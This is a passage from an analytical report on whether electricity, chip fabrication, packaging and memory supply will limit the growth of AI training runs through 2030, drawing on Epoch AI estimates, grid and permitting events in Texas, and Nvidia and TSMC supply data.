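Chips also do more computing per watt each year. According to Epoch AI, efficiency has improved 40% a year for leading AI chips and 26% a year for a broader set. Abilene uses about 810 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent. For Stargate New Mexico, Epoch projects 1,750 megawatts and 5.1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or about 340 watts each. The New Mexico site would have five times Abilene's computing capacity for about twice the power. A nine-month training run using the whole site, with 8-bit arithmetic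 and 40% utilization, would perform about 10²⁹ FLOP.

### Epoch AI's 2024 study

Most later work on power limits builds on *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Epoch AI published in 2024. It examined whether training compute could technically keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. Going from GPT-4 to a run of that size would multiply training compute by about as much as going from GPT-2 to GPT-4 did. Epoch expected power to be the tightest limit, followed by chip production, while training data and signal delays between chips would allow larger runs.

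The estimate of demand starts from Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 H100s needed 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030 and the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again. It also expected runs to last three times as long, which reduces the power needed at any one time. Dividing 5,000 by 4 × 2 × 3 gives roughly 200 times Llama's power, or about 6 gigawatts.

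The assumption that training runs will get longer now looks doubtful. If frontier runs stay at around two months, as recent reports suggest, the same calculation gives 17 gigawatts. If runs last nine months, Epoch's answer holds up well. Based on the New Mexico figures, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require a site of about 5 gigawatts with 2028 chips, and a smaller one with 2030 chips.

Epoch estimated that a single site could get 1 to 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, enough for training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It based the low end on Amazon's contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the high end on reports of a 5-gigawatt campus for OpenAI and Microsoft. Epoch considered more than 10 gigawatts at one site unlikely, because it expected all the data centers in Northern Virginia, the country's largest cluster, to need about that much by 2030.

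A developer can get more power by training one model at several sites. To estimate how much, Epoch worked down from the national total:

1. US data centers had about 40 gigawatts of capacity, and growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 by 2030.
2. Uses other than AI would need 60 of those, leaving 30 gigawatts for AI.
3. The largest company might hold a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, which comes to about 8 gigawatts.

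Allowing for uncertainty in these inputs widened the range to 2–45 gigawatts, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

In its feasibility study, Epoch estimated what companies could build but left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. It cautiously assumed that the power supply for data centers would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast.

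That caution made the estimate for AI too low. Epoch AI later calculated that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts worldwide. If half of those chips were in the United States, they would need 15 gigawatts, already half of what the 2024 study had allowed for 2030. Some of the chips were probably not yet installed, but that isn't enough to explain the gap.

### Later projections for 2030

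In 2025 Epoch AI returned to the question with the Electric Power Research Institute, a research organization that serves the utility industry. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) projects the power of the largest training run from three trends:

growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.15-fold, power grows 2.8-fold a year. The historical rate, measured directly from training clusters, was 2.2-fold. Epoch AI used rates of 2.2 to 2.9 and estimated that the largest run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts, but it did not model in detail whether that much electricity would be available. It also noted that if developers refuse to train for longer, compute might grow more slowly, instead of power growing faster to make up the difference.

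A few months earlier, Epoch had extrapolated the growth of the largest AI supercomputers, whose power needs had doubled every year since 2019. If that trend continued, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. That is 4.5 kilowatts per chip, including overhead. Epoch thought the chips and money were likely to be available but was less sure about the power, because no existing industrial site uses nearly that much. With the overhead factors above, 2 million Rubin chips at 2.3 kilowatts each would need about 11 gigawatts, though they would also do far more computing than the trend requires.

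*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, July 2026) gives 10 gigawatts for the end of the decade. These projections all extend trends from Epoch's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Nesov's estimate of 7 gigawatts for 2030 has a different starting point, which adds a little support.

### The largest sites in 2026

| Site | IT power in November 2026 | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
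|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 MW | – | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | below 824 MW | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico (OpenAI) | below 824 MW | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | below 824 MW | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, so New Carlisle must get less computing from each watt. It also estimates that New Carlisle needs about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling. The industry therefore reached the low end of the 2024 study's single-site range four years early.

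According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is equivalent to growing 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity, also from Epoch AI, has grown 3.3-fold a year. Computing per watt has therefore risen 1.4-fold a year, in line with the trend in chip efficiency.

Known data center plans fall short of the trend in power. If the largest data center's power kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's 1.037 gigawatts, it would reach about 3.7 gigawatts by mid-2028. The largest project Epoch lists is due to have 2.3 gigawatts by then. But Epoch lists a planned site only once construction has begun, and sites take less than two years to build, so a company could still start a bigger one in time for mid-2028.

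Announced capacity far exceeds working capacity. In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate program had 0.3 gigawatts in operation, while Epoch projected more than 9 for 2029. Even after Abilene reached its full size of about 1.2 gigawatts, the program had only about an eighth of the planned total. Projects can also recover from delays. Microsoft stopped work on the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025, yet Epoch expects the site to be the largest of all in 2028.

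### Why new power takes so long

Utilities and grid operators work on much longer schedules than data center builders. New US power plants recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. A transmission line typically takes about ten years, and a large transformer can take two years to arrive. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but that helps only if the developer can get turbines and a connection. Demand for on-site gas equipment has brought new suppliers into the market, which suggests that the established ones could not keep up.

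The shortage is partly regional. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that PJM, the largest US grid operator, could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand. The Texas grid operator forecasts a shortfall for summer 2028. Elsewhere the power exists, but congested lines keep it from reaching customers. Congestion and similar inefficiencies cost US grids $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than in 2022, according to Works in Progress.

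Competing users can also block a project. Two utilities challenged Amazon's Pennsylvania nuclear contract, arguing that a data center fed directly by a power plant avoids paying its share of grid costs. They wanted to limit Amazon to 300 of the 960 megawatts. Neighbors object to noise, water use and pollution. In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply near the first Colossus site after xAI installed gas turbines there, according to University of Tennessee researchers whom Ostrovsky cites.

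### The Texas pause

Texas, the largest US data center market after Virginia, shows how quickly such objections can turn into policy. By August 2026, developers had asked to connect projects totaling more than 474 gigawatts of demand, about 90% of it for data centers. The state's record peak demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking a connection. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), responded the same day by pausing its study of the first group of large projects, called Batch Zero. It also stopped approving the start-up of data centers of 75 megawatts or more. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers.

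Many of the requests were speculative. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* describes how ERCOT sorted them in September:

| ERCOT's decision | Projects | Total demand |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Second tier, for further study | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

Even the top tier equals nearly three quarters of the state's record peak, so weeding out weak projects doesn't remove the problem.

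Abbott lost his reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a stricter moratorium. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that opposition had been growing all year among Democrats and Republicans. By November 16, the environmental agency was issuing permits again. One of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

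As of November 28, nobody had found a public notice ending the pause on grid connections. ERCOT was to report its findings by December 10, and the state's utility commissioners planned to discuss them a week later. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the audited projects answered ERCOT's questions, but only six were willing to make their answers public. Hinojosa takes office in January and has promised to halt projects until legislators pass new rules, so the pause could well last longer.

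The pause is mostly a deliberate slowdown, though worry about a real shortage helped cause it. It seems to have come too late to affect the systems that developers are training on now, since Abilene reached full operation while it was in force. It puts at risk projects that would open in 2027 or later. Developers can move some of them to other states, unless opposition grows there too.

### Ways around the grid

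Generating power on site, or "behind the meter", avoids the wait for a grid connection. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center into operation in 122 days. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) argue in *US Grid Constraints*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that the grid can't add capacity fast enough for the largest buyers. They forecast that data centers with their own power could exceed 40 gigawatts by 2028 and make up more than half of each year's additions. On-site gas also needs pipelines and air permits, so it is still subject to local politics, as it was in Memphis and Texas.

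Data centers could also use the existing grid better. Grids have enough power plants to meet demand in the hottest and coldest hours of the year, and much of that capacity is idle the rest of the time. Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* describes a Duke University study that found the present US grid could free up 76 gigawatts for new data centers if they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% at the right moments. That is equivalent to switching everything off for 22 hours a year, a trivial loss of computing. Batteries, which run for a few hours at a time, could cover some of those peaks, although they are much less useful for running a data center on solar power through the night. However, Ostrovsky remarks that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

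A developer can draw on several power grids by spreading a training run over several sites. Each site processes its own share of the training data, and the sites then exchange their updates to the model. For a model with 16 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), one exchange would take about five seconds through a single 2024 network switch, which would limit a 300-day run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expected links between data centers to be roughly 100 to 400 times as fast by 2030, enough for at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and thought the extra fiber would cost little compared with the chips. Google has already trained models across several campuses. In a later report, Epoch sketched a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but judged that developers would probably build multi-gigawatt sites first, which fits what they are doing now.

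Companies can also build data centers in other countries. A campus planned at Neom in Saudi Arabia would have 1.5 gigawatts of power capacity, with the first 300 megawatts due in 2028, according to Epoch AI. That first phase would open no sooner than the large American projects. Epoch also warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt investment in the Gulf.

### Is power the binding limit?

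Many people in the industry have seen electricity as the main constraint on AI computing. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang called AI a power-limited industry. OpenAI's Sam Altman answered "Electrons" when asked what would most speed up the supply of compute. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* also treats electricity as the most binding constraint on US computing capacity, but as a premise, not a finding.

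The main reply is that electricity is cheap compared with the chips it runs. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes to computing equipment. Recovering the $38 billion over five years at a 10% return takes $10 billion a year. At the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that data centers paid in 2024, the electricity to run the site at full load all year would cost about $1.1 billion, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the total yearly cost by only about 10%. An owner whose chips sit idle for lack of power loses about $7 billion a year on the computing equipment alone, so it makes sense to pay two or three times the normal price to start sooner.

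New power plants are affordable too. The 2024 study estimated that gas power, even with expensive carbon capture, would add only 20% to the cost of H100s. It projected that this share would double by 2030, assuming that the price of chips per operation would fall faster than their energy use per operation, so each dollar of chips would need more power. So far this has not happened, and Epoch AI now finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed.

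The reply is convincing for a single company, which can outbid other buyers for a turbine or a grid connection, but weaker for the industry as a whole. If factories can make only so many turbines in a year, higher bids only change who gets them until new factories are built. Money is also of limited use against a moratorium. Still, the record since 2024 favors the reply. Developers have built large sites faster than the early estimates assumed, and Epoch's figures for US AI power in 2030 have risen from 30 gigawatts, published in 2024, to more than 50 in 2025 and possibly 100 in 2026.

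However, US AI power cannot keep doubling every year for long. If it started from 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, it would reach 480 gigawatts at the end of 2030, as much as the whole country generated on average in 2023. Growth to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030 is much more plausible. It would require an average of 17 gigawatts of new supply a year, less than the 25 gigawatts of gas plants the United States added a year between 2000 and 2010. But AI power would then grow only about 1.5-fold a year. With efficiency improving 1.4-fold a year, US computing capacity would grow about twofold a year, somewhat below the recent worldwide rate of around 2.5-fold.

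Power would constrain the largest training run less than the industry as a whole. Under the 2024 study's assumptions, one company could direct 26 of those 100 gigawatts to a single run, well above the 4 to 16 that Epoch and EPRI project. Even if the company used only a fifth of its capacity for the run, which is closer to OpenAI's recent practice, the run would have about 7 gigawatts. A national power shortage would therefore probably slow growth in serving users and running experiments before it stopped the largest training runs from growing, provided developers can train across several sites.

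## Production data on chips and memory

A developer with money and electricity still needs chips, and only a few companies can make them. For at least a year or two ahead, chip supply is easier to forecast than investors' moods or local politics, because factories take so long to build that most near-term capacity already exists or is under construction. In late 2026, both Nvidia and TSMC, its main manufacturer, said they could not meet demand.

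### From wafer to server

Factories make AI chips by printing many copies of a processor on a silicon disk called a wafer. TSMC's most advanced wafers come in three generations, named 5, 3 and 2 nanometers from oldest to newest. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that these generations brought in 69% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while 2-nanometer wafers alone brought in 8%. TSMC expects to double its 2-nanometer output in 2027 and plans three more factories for 3-nanometer chips.

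New factories take years to increase supply. TSMC has finished building its second Arizona factory and is installing equipment, but mass production will start only in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. An extra 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, Taiwan, should follow in the first half of 2028. The Tainan schedule is much shorter than the four to five years Edelman and Ho allowed for a new leading-edge factory, probably because TSMC already has factories and staff there.

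TSMC's budget gives a rough idea of how fast its total wafer capacity can grow. It plans capex of $60–64 billion in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*. For 2027, analysts expect $75 billion on average, and UBS expects $90 billion. Epoch AI found that from 2014 to 2023 TSMC's capex grew 15% a year and its wafer capacity 8%. At that ratio, the 2027 estimates imply capacity growth of 11–24% a year. The supply of AI computing power can grow faster than this only if AI chips take wafers from phones and other products, or if each wafer provides more computing power.

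The next stage is packaging, which joins processors to their memory. In TSMC's method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), processors and memory sit side by side on a layer of silicon with dense wiring. The layer sits on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of the server. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of more than 106,000 packaging wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* repeats a Taiwanese newspaper's figures of more than 130,000 and 200,000 for those years. Packaging plants can expand faster than wafer factories, but their equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, as Chen reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

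Testing the chips takes up capacity too. Blackwell chips reportedly need three to four times as long on the test equipment as Nvidia's previous generation, and Rubin chips could need up to seven times as long. A plant therefore needs several times as many testers to ship the same number of chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. A Blackwell chip has eight stacks. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. In 2024, one analyst firm expected production to grow 45% a year until 2028. The manufacturers achieved much of their early growth by converting production lines for ordinary memory. Conversion is quick but leaves less ordinary memory for phones and computers. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim explains that the manufacturers now lack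 clean rooms, the dust-free halls in which chips are made. Few companies can build these, and all are fully booked.

Server makers then assemble the finished chips into racks. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* reports TrendForce's estimate that AI server shipments will grow 31% in 2026. The total computing power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so computing power per server must be rising quickly. Assembly doesn't seem to be a serious limit. Nvidia's largest customers put its new Vera Rubin racks to work in about a month, half the time the previous generation took, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

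### What the 2024 study expected

As part of a 2024 study, Epoch AI examined whether chip factories could supply a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Such a run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get about 20% of the world's supply, factories would have to produce close to 100 million.

Epoch projected the supply in four steps:

1. Production of AI chips would grow 30–100% a year, in line with packaging and HBM.
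2. Each new chip would be 44% faster than the previous year's.
3. The best-supplied developer would hold 10–40% of all chips and could use 80% of its share for training.
4. The run would last between two and nine months.

The median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for a single developer's training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million, or 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

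Supply has grown faster than Epoch's median since then. TSMC had the capacity to package 33,000–35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 if it met its plan for that year. If the two estimates for 2026 describe the end of the year, capacity has since grown 77–96% a year, near the top of the projected range. The median also implied a world total of roughly 385 million H100-equivalents by 2030, given Epoch's best guess that one developer could devote 26% of the total to training. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. That stock will reach 385 million in early 2029 if it grows 2.5-fold a year, or in the first half of 2030 if it doubles each year.

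However, the 80% training share looks too high. Epoch reasoned that developers should use about as much compute to serve a model as to train it, so if training compute quadruples each year, serving last year's model takes only about a quarter of the compute needed to train this year's. In practice, reinforcement learning and heavy use have greatly increased the compute needed for serving, and researchers' experiments use more compute than the final training runs. If a developer could put only a quarter of its chips into one run, as OpenAI's recent allocation suggests, the median would fall to about 2.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, still slightly above the trend for 2030.

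Epoch was also wrong to treat wafers as plentiful. It calculated that 2 million H100s, roughly the expected output for 2024, would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometer capacity. But 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports a forecast by the research firm DIGITIMES of 26 million high-end AI chips in 2027. If each contained two processors the size of an H100's, as Blackwell roughly does, they would need 130% of TSMC's 2024 5-nanometer capacity. Many will be smaller, but the comparison shows that AI has grown from a minor user of advanced wafers into a competitor with Apple for them.

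### The latency wall

The same study examined a limit that extra chips cannot remove. A training system processes text in batches and adjusts the model after each one, so it has to finish one batch before starting the next. Within a batch, the data also has to pass through the model's layers in order. This gives a minimum duration:

shortest possible run = number of batches × number of layers × minimum time per layer

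In a server with eight chips, one multiplication of large matrices takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and combining the results takes another 9.2. Epoch AI counted eight such steps per layer, four forward through the model and four back, which take about 110 microseconds. At that speed, with batches of 60 million tokens, a training run of up to nine months could use at most about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Very large systems also have to pass results between servers, which raises the time per layer to around 400 microseconds and lowers the maximum to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Allowing for larger batches and other uncertainties, Epoch put the maximum between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

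Growth of four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4 would reach the low end of that range around 2031, but shorter runs would hit a lower limit. In Epoch's formula with fixed batches, the largest possible run grows with the 1.5th power of its duration, so a two-month run could use only about a tenth as much compute as a nine-month one. That would reduce the 7 × 10³⁰ figure to 7 × 10²⁹, which the trend reaches around 2030. A developer close to that limit could train for longer. Epoch suggested, among other remedies, putting more chips in each server, and Nvidia's current racks link 72, compared with the eight the study assumed. Latency is therefore unlikely to slow growth before chip supply does.

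### Which stage limits output now

Nvidia's latest results are strong evidence of high demand. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 103% more than a year before. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of that revenue. Nvidia first forecast growth of 70% for its fiscal year 2028, which nearly matches calendar 2027. Hsiao noted in *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%* (2026) that this figure reflected the supply Nvidia could secure. In November, Nvidia raised the forecast to 75%.

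Nvidia seems to have based its growth forecast on what its suppliers have promised to deliver. It has committed to buy $203 billion of components and manufacturing capacity in fiscal 2028. At its expected gross margin of 72–73%, those purchases would support about $740 billion of revenue. Its fiscal 2027 revenue should be around $420 billion, assuming roughly $80 billion in the first quarter, so 75% growth would bring it to about $735 billion.

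In MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Says AI Demand Still Outstrips Supply Despite Export Controls*, an analyst recalls that Nvidia had earlier indicated it would grow about 100% without supply limits. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, gave no new figure but said that demand remained well above supply. If price-performance improves 1.49-fold, 75% more revenue buys 2.6 times as much computing power, and 100% more buys three times as much. On these figures, shortages would cost Nvidia about an eighth of its potential sales in 2027. That loss is modest, but it would grow if supply fell short by a similar proportion every year.

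Nvidia's supply commitments are the best evidence of a memory shortage. They rose from $119 billion to $279 billion and then to $390 billion within two quarters, and Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. Part of the rise may reflect higher memory prices, but a company rarely commits to buying memory years ahead unless it fears that other buyers will take the supply first.

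The main evidence on wafer supply comes from TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei. In October he said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's 3-nanometer, 2-nanometer and packaging capacity were all short in the third quarter. Wei had called packaging capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

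The packaging shortage should ease first. DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need an average of 180,000 packaging wafers a month in 2027. If capacity rises steadily during the year, both published estimates give an average of about 165,000, which is 8% less than they need. But other companies can also package chips, and DIGITIMES expects two contractors, ASE and Amkor, to do similar work on 466,000 wafers in 2027. That is more than a fifth of TSMC's expected volume and 5.5 times the contractors' total for 2026. Nobody can add leading-edge wafers or clean rooms for memory that quickly, so wafers and memory look likely to be in the shortest supply in 2027.

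The evidence is not good enough to rank those two. IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027* reports that Kress named wafers, substrates and advanced packaging as critical components to expand. But Nvidia's largest new contracts were for memory. Talk of shortages also helps suppliers raise prices, and customers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to order too much.

The 30% rise in rental prices in early 2026 also points to a real shortage, but not to whether chips, power or buildings were scarce. Heim points out that AI companies tend to ration use before they raise prices. In late March, some of Claude's heaviest users reached their five-hour limits within 20 minutes. Rental prices and sales may therefore understate the shortage.

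In a 2024 study, Epoch expected power to run short before chips. For 2027, chips appear likely to run short first. Kress said that data center space and power for that year were largely in line with plans, as was part of what Nvidia needs for 2028. She has an interest in reassuring investors, but Nvidia would probably not order $203 billion of supplies for one year if it were worried about power. Power could run short first in 2028 if new factories open on time and local opposition to data centers spreads.

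Shortages have raised costs only a little so far. TSMC is reportedly considering price increases of up to 20% for packaging and 5–10% for advanced wafers. Nvidia's costs are only about a quarter of its revenue, so if they all rose by 20% and it passed on only the added cost, its prices would rise by about 5%. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% next quarter because it has absorbed some of the increase. It plans new prices for fiscal 2028. The larger risk to price-performance is that Nvidia uses the shortage to increase its own margin.

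### How far ahead the order books reach

Production data are a good guide to chip and memory supply in 2027 and a fair one for 2028. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026) reports that Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028. Any factories that could relieve the bottleneck before then would already have to be nearly complete.

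Nvidia's commitments drop from $203 billion in fiscal 2028 to $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion for all later years combined. Companies don't need to order most components three years ahead, so the decline doesn't mean that Nvidia expects to sell less. TSMC likewise said in October that it was too early to give capital spending figures for the years after 2026, although it expects to spend much more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years.

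Even plans for the near future change quickly. By July 2026, TSMC's expected need for equipment had almost doubled in six months, to 1.9 times its original estimate. Today's production figures are therefore of little use for forecasting supply in 2029 or 2030, which depends mainly on how many factories companies decide to build in the next two years, and that depends on how much revenue they expect AI to generate.

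### Who uses the world's AI compute

Total chip supply limits a leading developer only once the developer can no longer increase its share of that supply. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much further that share could grow. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if new chips take one quarter to start running, or 12 million if they take two.

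Epoch then estimated what each of the five best-supplied developers used:

| Developer | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | its own figures for data center power |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | an OpenAI memo, cloud bills and one large Amazon campus |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | its Colossus data centers |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's roughly 4 million | Google's division of computing between its cloud business and other uses |
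| Meta Superintelligence Labs | perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | outside estimates from mid-2025 |

The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable. Epoch converted the company's 1.9 gigawatts into 1.7 million chips by assuming a mix of Nvidia generations, and got a broadly similar result by dividing OpenAI's reported $16 billion cloud bill by plausible rental prices. If the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling, the true chip count would be up to 30% lower. Epoch puts OpenAI's share of the world's operating compute at 10–15%, based on a world total of 12 to 16 million chips.

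The evidence for the other companies is weaker. The memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts came from a competitor, and Anthropic's cloud bill was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Google said about half of its AI computing went to its cloud business, but that half includes some use of DeepMind's models. Meta also uses its chips to choose advertisements and videos, and it shifted its priorities toward frontier AI late in 2025.

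The table adds up to roughly 6.5 million, or 40% of the compute in operation. Epoch's conclusion that the five together used less than half seems fairly safe, but their share would be close to half if chips took two quarters to install, and closer still if the total included the chips that Microsoft and other cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers. Epoch describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual data.

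The rest of the world's AI chips serve smaller developers, open models, advertising systems, and work in fields such as biology and robotics. Some of that compute is for sale. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which is more than it spent on compute in 2025.

### When the leading developers run out of room

If OpenAI and Anthropic start from 20% of operating compute, the top of Epoch's range, and quadruple theirs every year while the world triples its own, their share grows by a third each year:

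share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

It reaches 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which would be the end of 2030. The result is sensitive to how fast the world's stock grows:

| Yearly growth of the world's AI compute | Time until the two companies use 40% | Time until they use 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (as in 2025) | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
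| 2-fold | 1 year | 2 years |

The middle row looks more realistic than the first. The stock tripled in 2025, but if sales of computing power keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow to that rate. In that case the two companies would reach 80% at the end of 2028, two years earlier than in Epoch's example.

They would probably slow down well before that. Long-term contracts cover much of the remaining capacity, and Google and Meta, which own about a third of it, have frontier models of their own. If all five leading developers quadrupled their compute each year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would need every AI chip on Earth by the end of 2027. So at least some of them must already be growing more slowly than fourfold a year, or will be soon. OpenAI may be one of them. Its internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12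 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, and its compute perhaps 3.5-fold.

Once their share stops growing, fourfold annual growth would require the industry's spending to rise 2.7- to 3.1-fold a year, depending on how fast price-performance improves. Spending would then go from $1 trillion in 2027 to $7–9 trillion in 2029, or 6–8% of today's world output.

Factories would struggle to supply that much computing power. Suppose AI chips eventually use all the leading-edge wafers available to them. If wafer capacity then grows 11–24% a year and chips keep getting 44% faster each year, annual production of computing power would grow 1.6- to 1.8-fold a year. This estimate may be too high, since chips have become faster partly by using more silicon.

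### Ways to raise the ceiling

Chipmakers are building new factories on a scale that makes a permanent shortage unlikely. TSMC plans 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six abroad. It is also considering building in Texas and has discussed working with Terafab, a chip factory project started by Tesla and SpaceX, on the condition that TSMC runs the plant. But most of these factories cannot add to output before 2028.

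TSMC has good reason to be cautious about building more chip factories, which are so expensive that they have to run almost full to make money. Heim says, with some exaggeration, that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built one without a customer and used less than 80% of its capacity. Nvidia's long contracts move part of this risk to Nvidia, and Kress has said the company could also pay suppliers in advance. These arrangements should help expand production of memory and substrates, where a guaranteed buyer may be enough to justify a new plant. They also mean a fall in AI demand would hurt Nvidia and its suppliers at the same time.

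Rival chip designs do little to increase the total supply, because most of them come from the same factories. DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 86% of high-end AI chips in 2027. Broadcom and MediaTek, which help Google make its TPUs, will together need 393,000 packaging wafers that year, nearly as many as the 400,000 that Nvidia is adding. When Amazon's chip unit obtained more 3-nanometer capacity in 2026, less remained for others. Competing designs can lower prices and weaken Nvidia's hold on the market, but they add to the total only if they use different suppliers. Amazon plans to use Intel's packaging for some of its Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to do so for its TPU v9 a year later, though those chips will still need advanced wafers and HBM.

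Better efficiency can get more work out of a fixed number of chips. Token prices fell almost 60% between May and November 2026 despite a chip shortage, which suggests that companies were getting much more work out of each chip or moving customers to smaller models. But cheaper tokens increased demand, so the savings did not leave chips idle. Improvements in chips are already part of the 2.5-fold trend, so they can raise the ceiling only if they speed up, and more expensive memory makes that harder.

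A developer can also move compute from serving users to training. OpenAI seems to have made a similar choice between products in 2026, when it began to close its video service, Sora, while use of its coding assistant grew quickly. A company that raised the share of its compute used for final training runs from a quarter to a half could double its largest run. That would cover less than six months of growth at 4.5-fold a year. Putting every chip into training would cover about one year, but the company would give up all its revenue and experiments.

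## Scaling experiments: what more compute buys

A shortage of money, power or chips slows AI progress only to the extent that extra compute makes models better. Researchers measure this by training many models of different sizes and recording how each performs. The results for pretraining are very regular, but they describe a model's error in predicting text, which customers never see. Results for reinforcement learning are newer and less regular, and they come from models much smaller than the ones companies sell.

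### What a tenfold increase does

In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a better model has a lower loss. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many small, cheap runs and then use to predict the loss of a much larger one. The best-known one comes from DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model in 2022:

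*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

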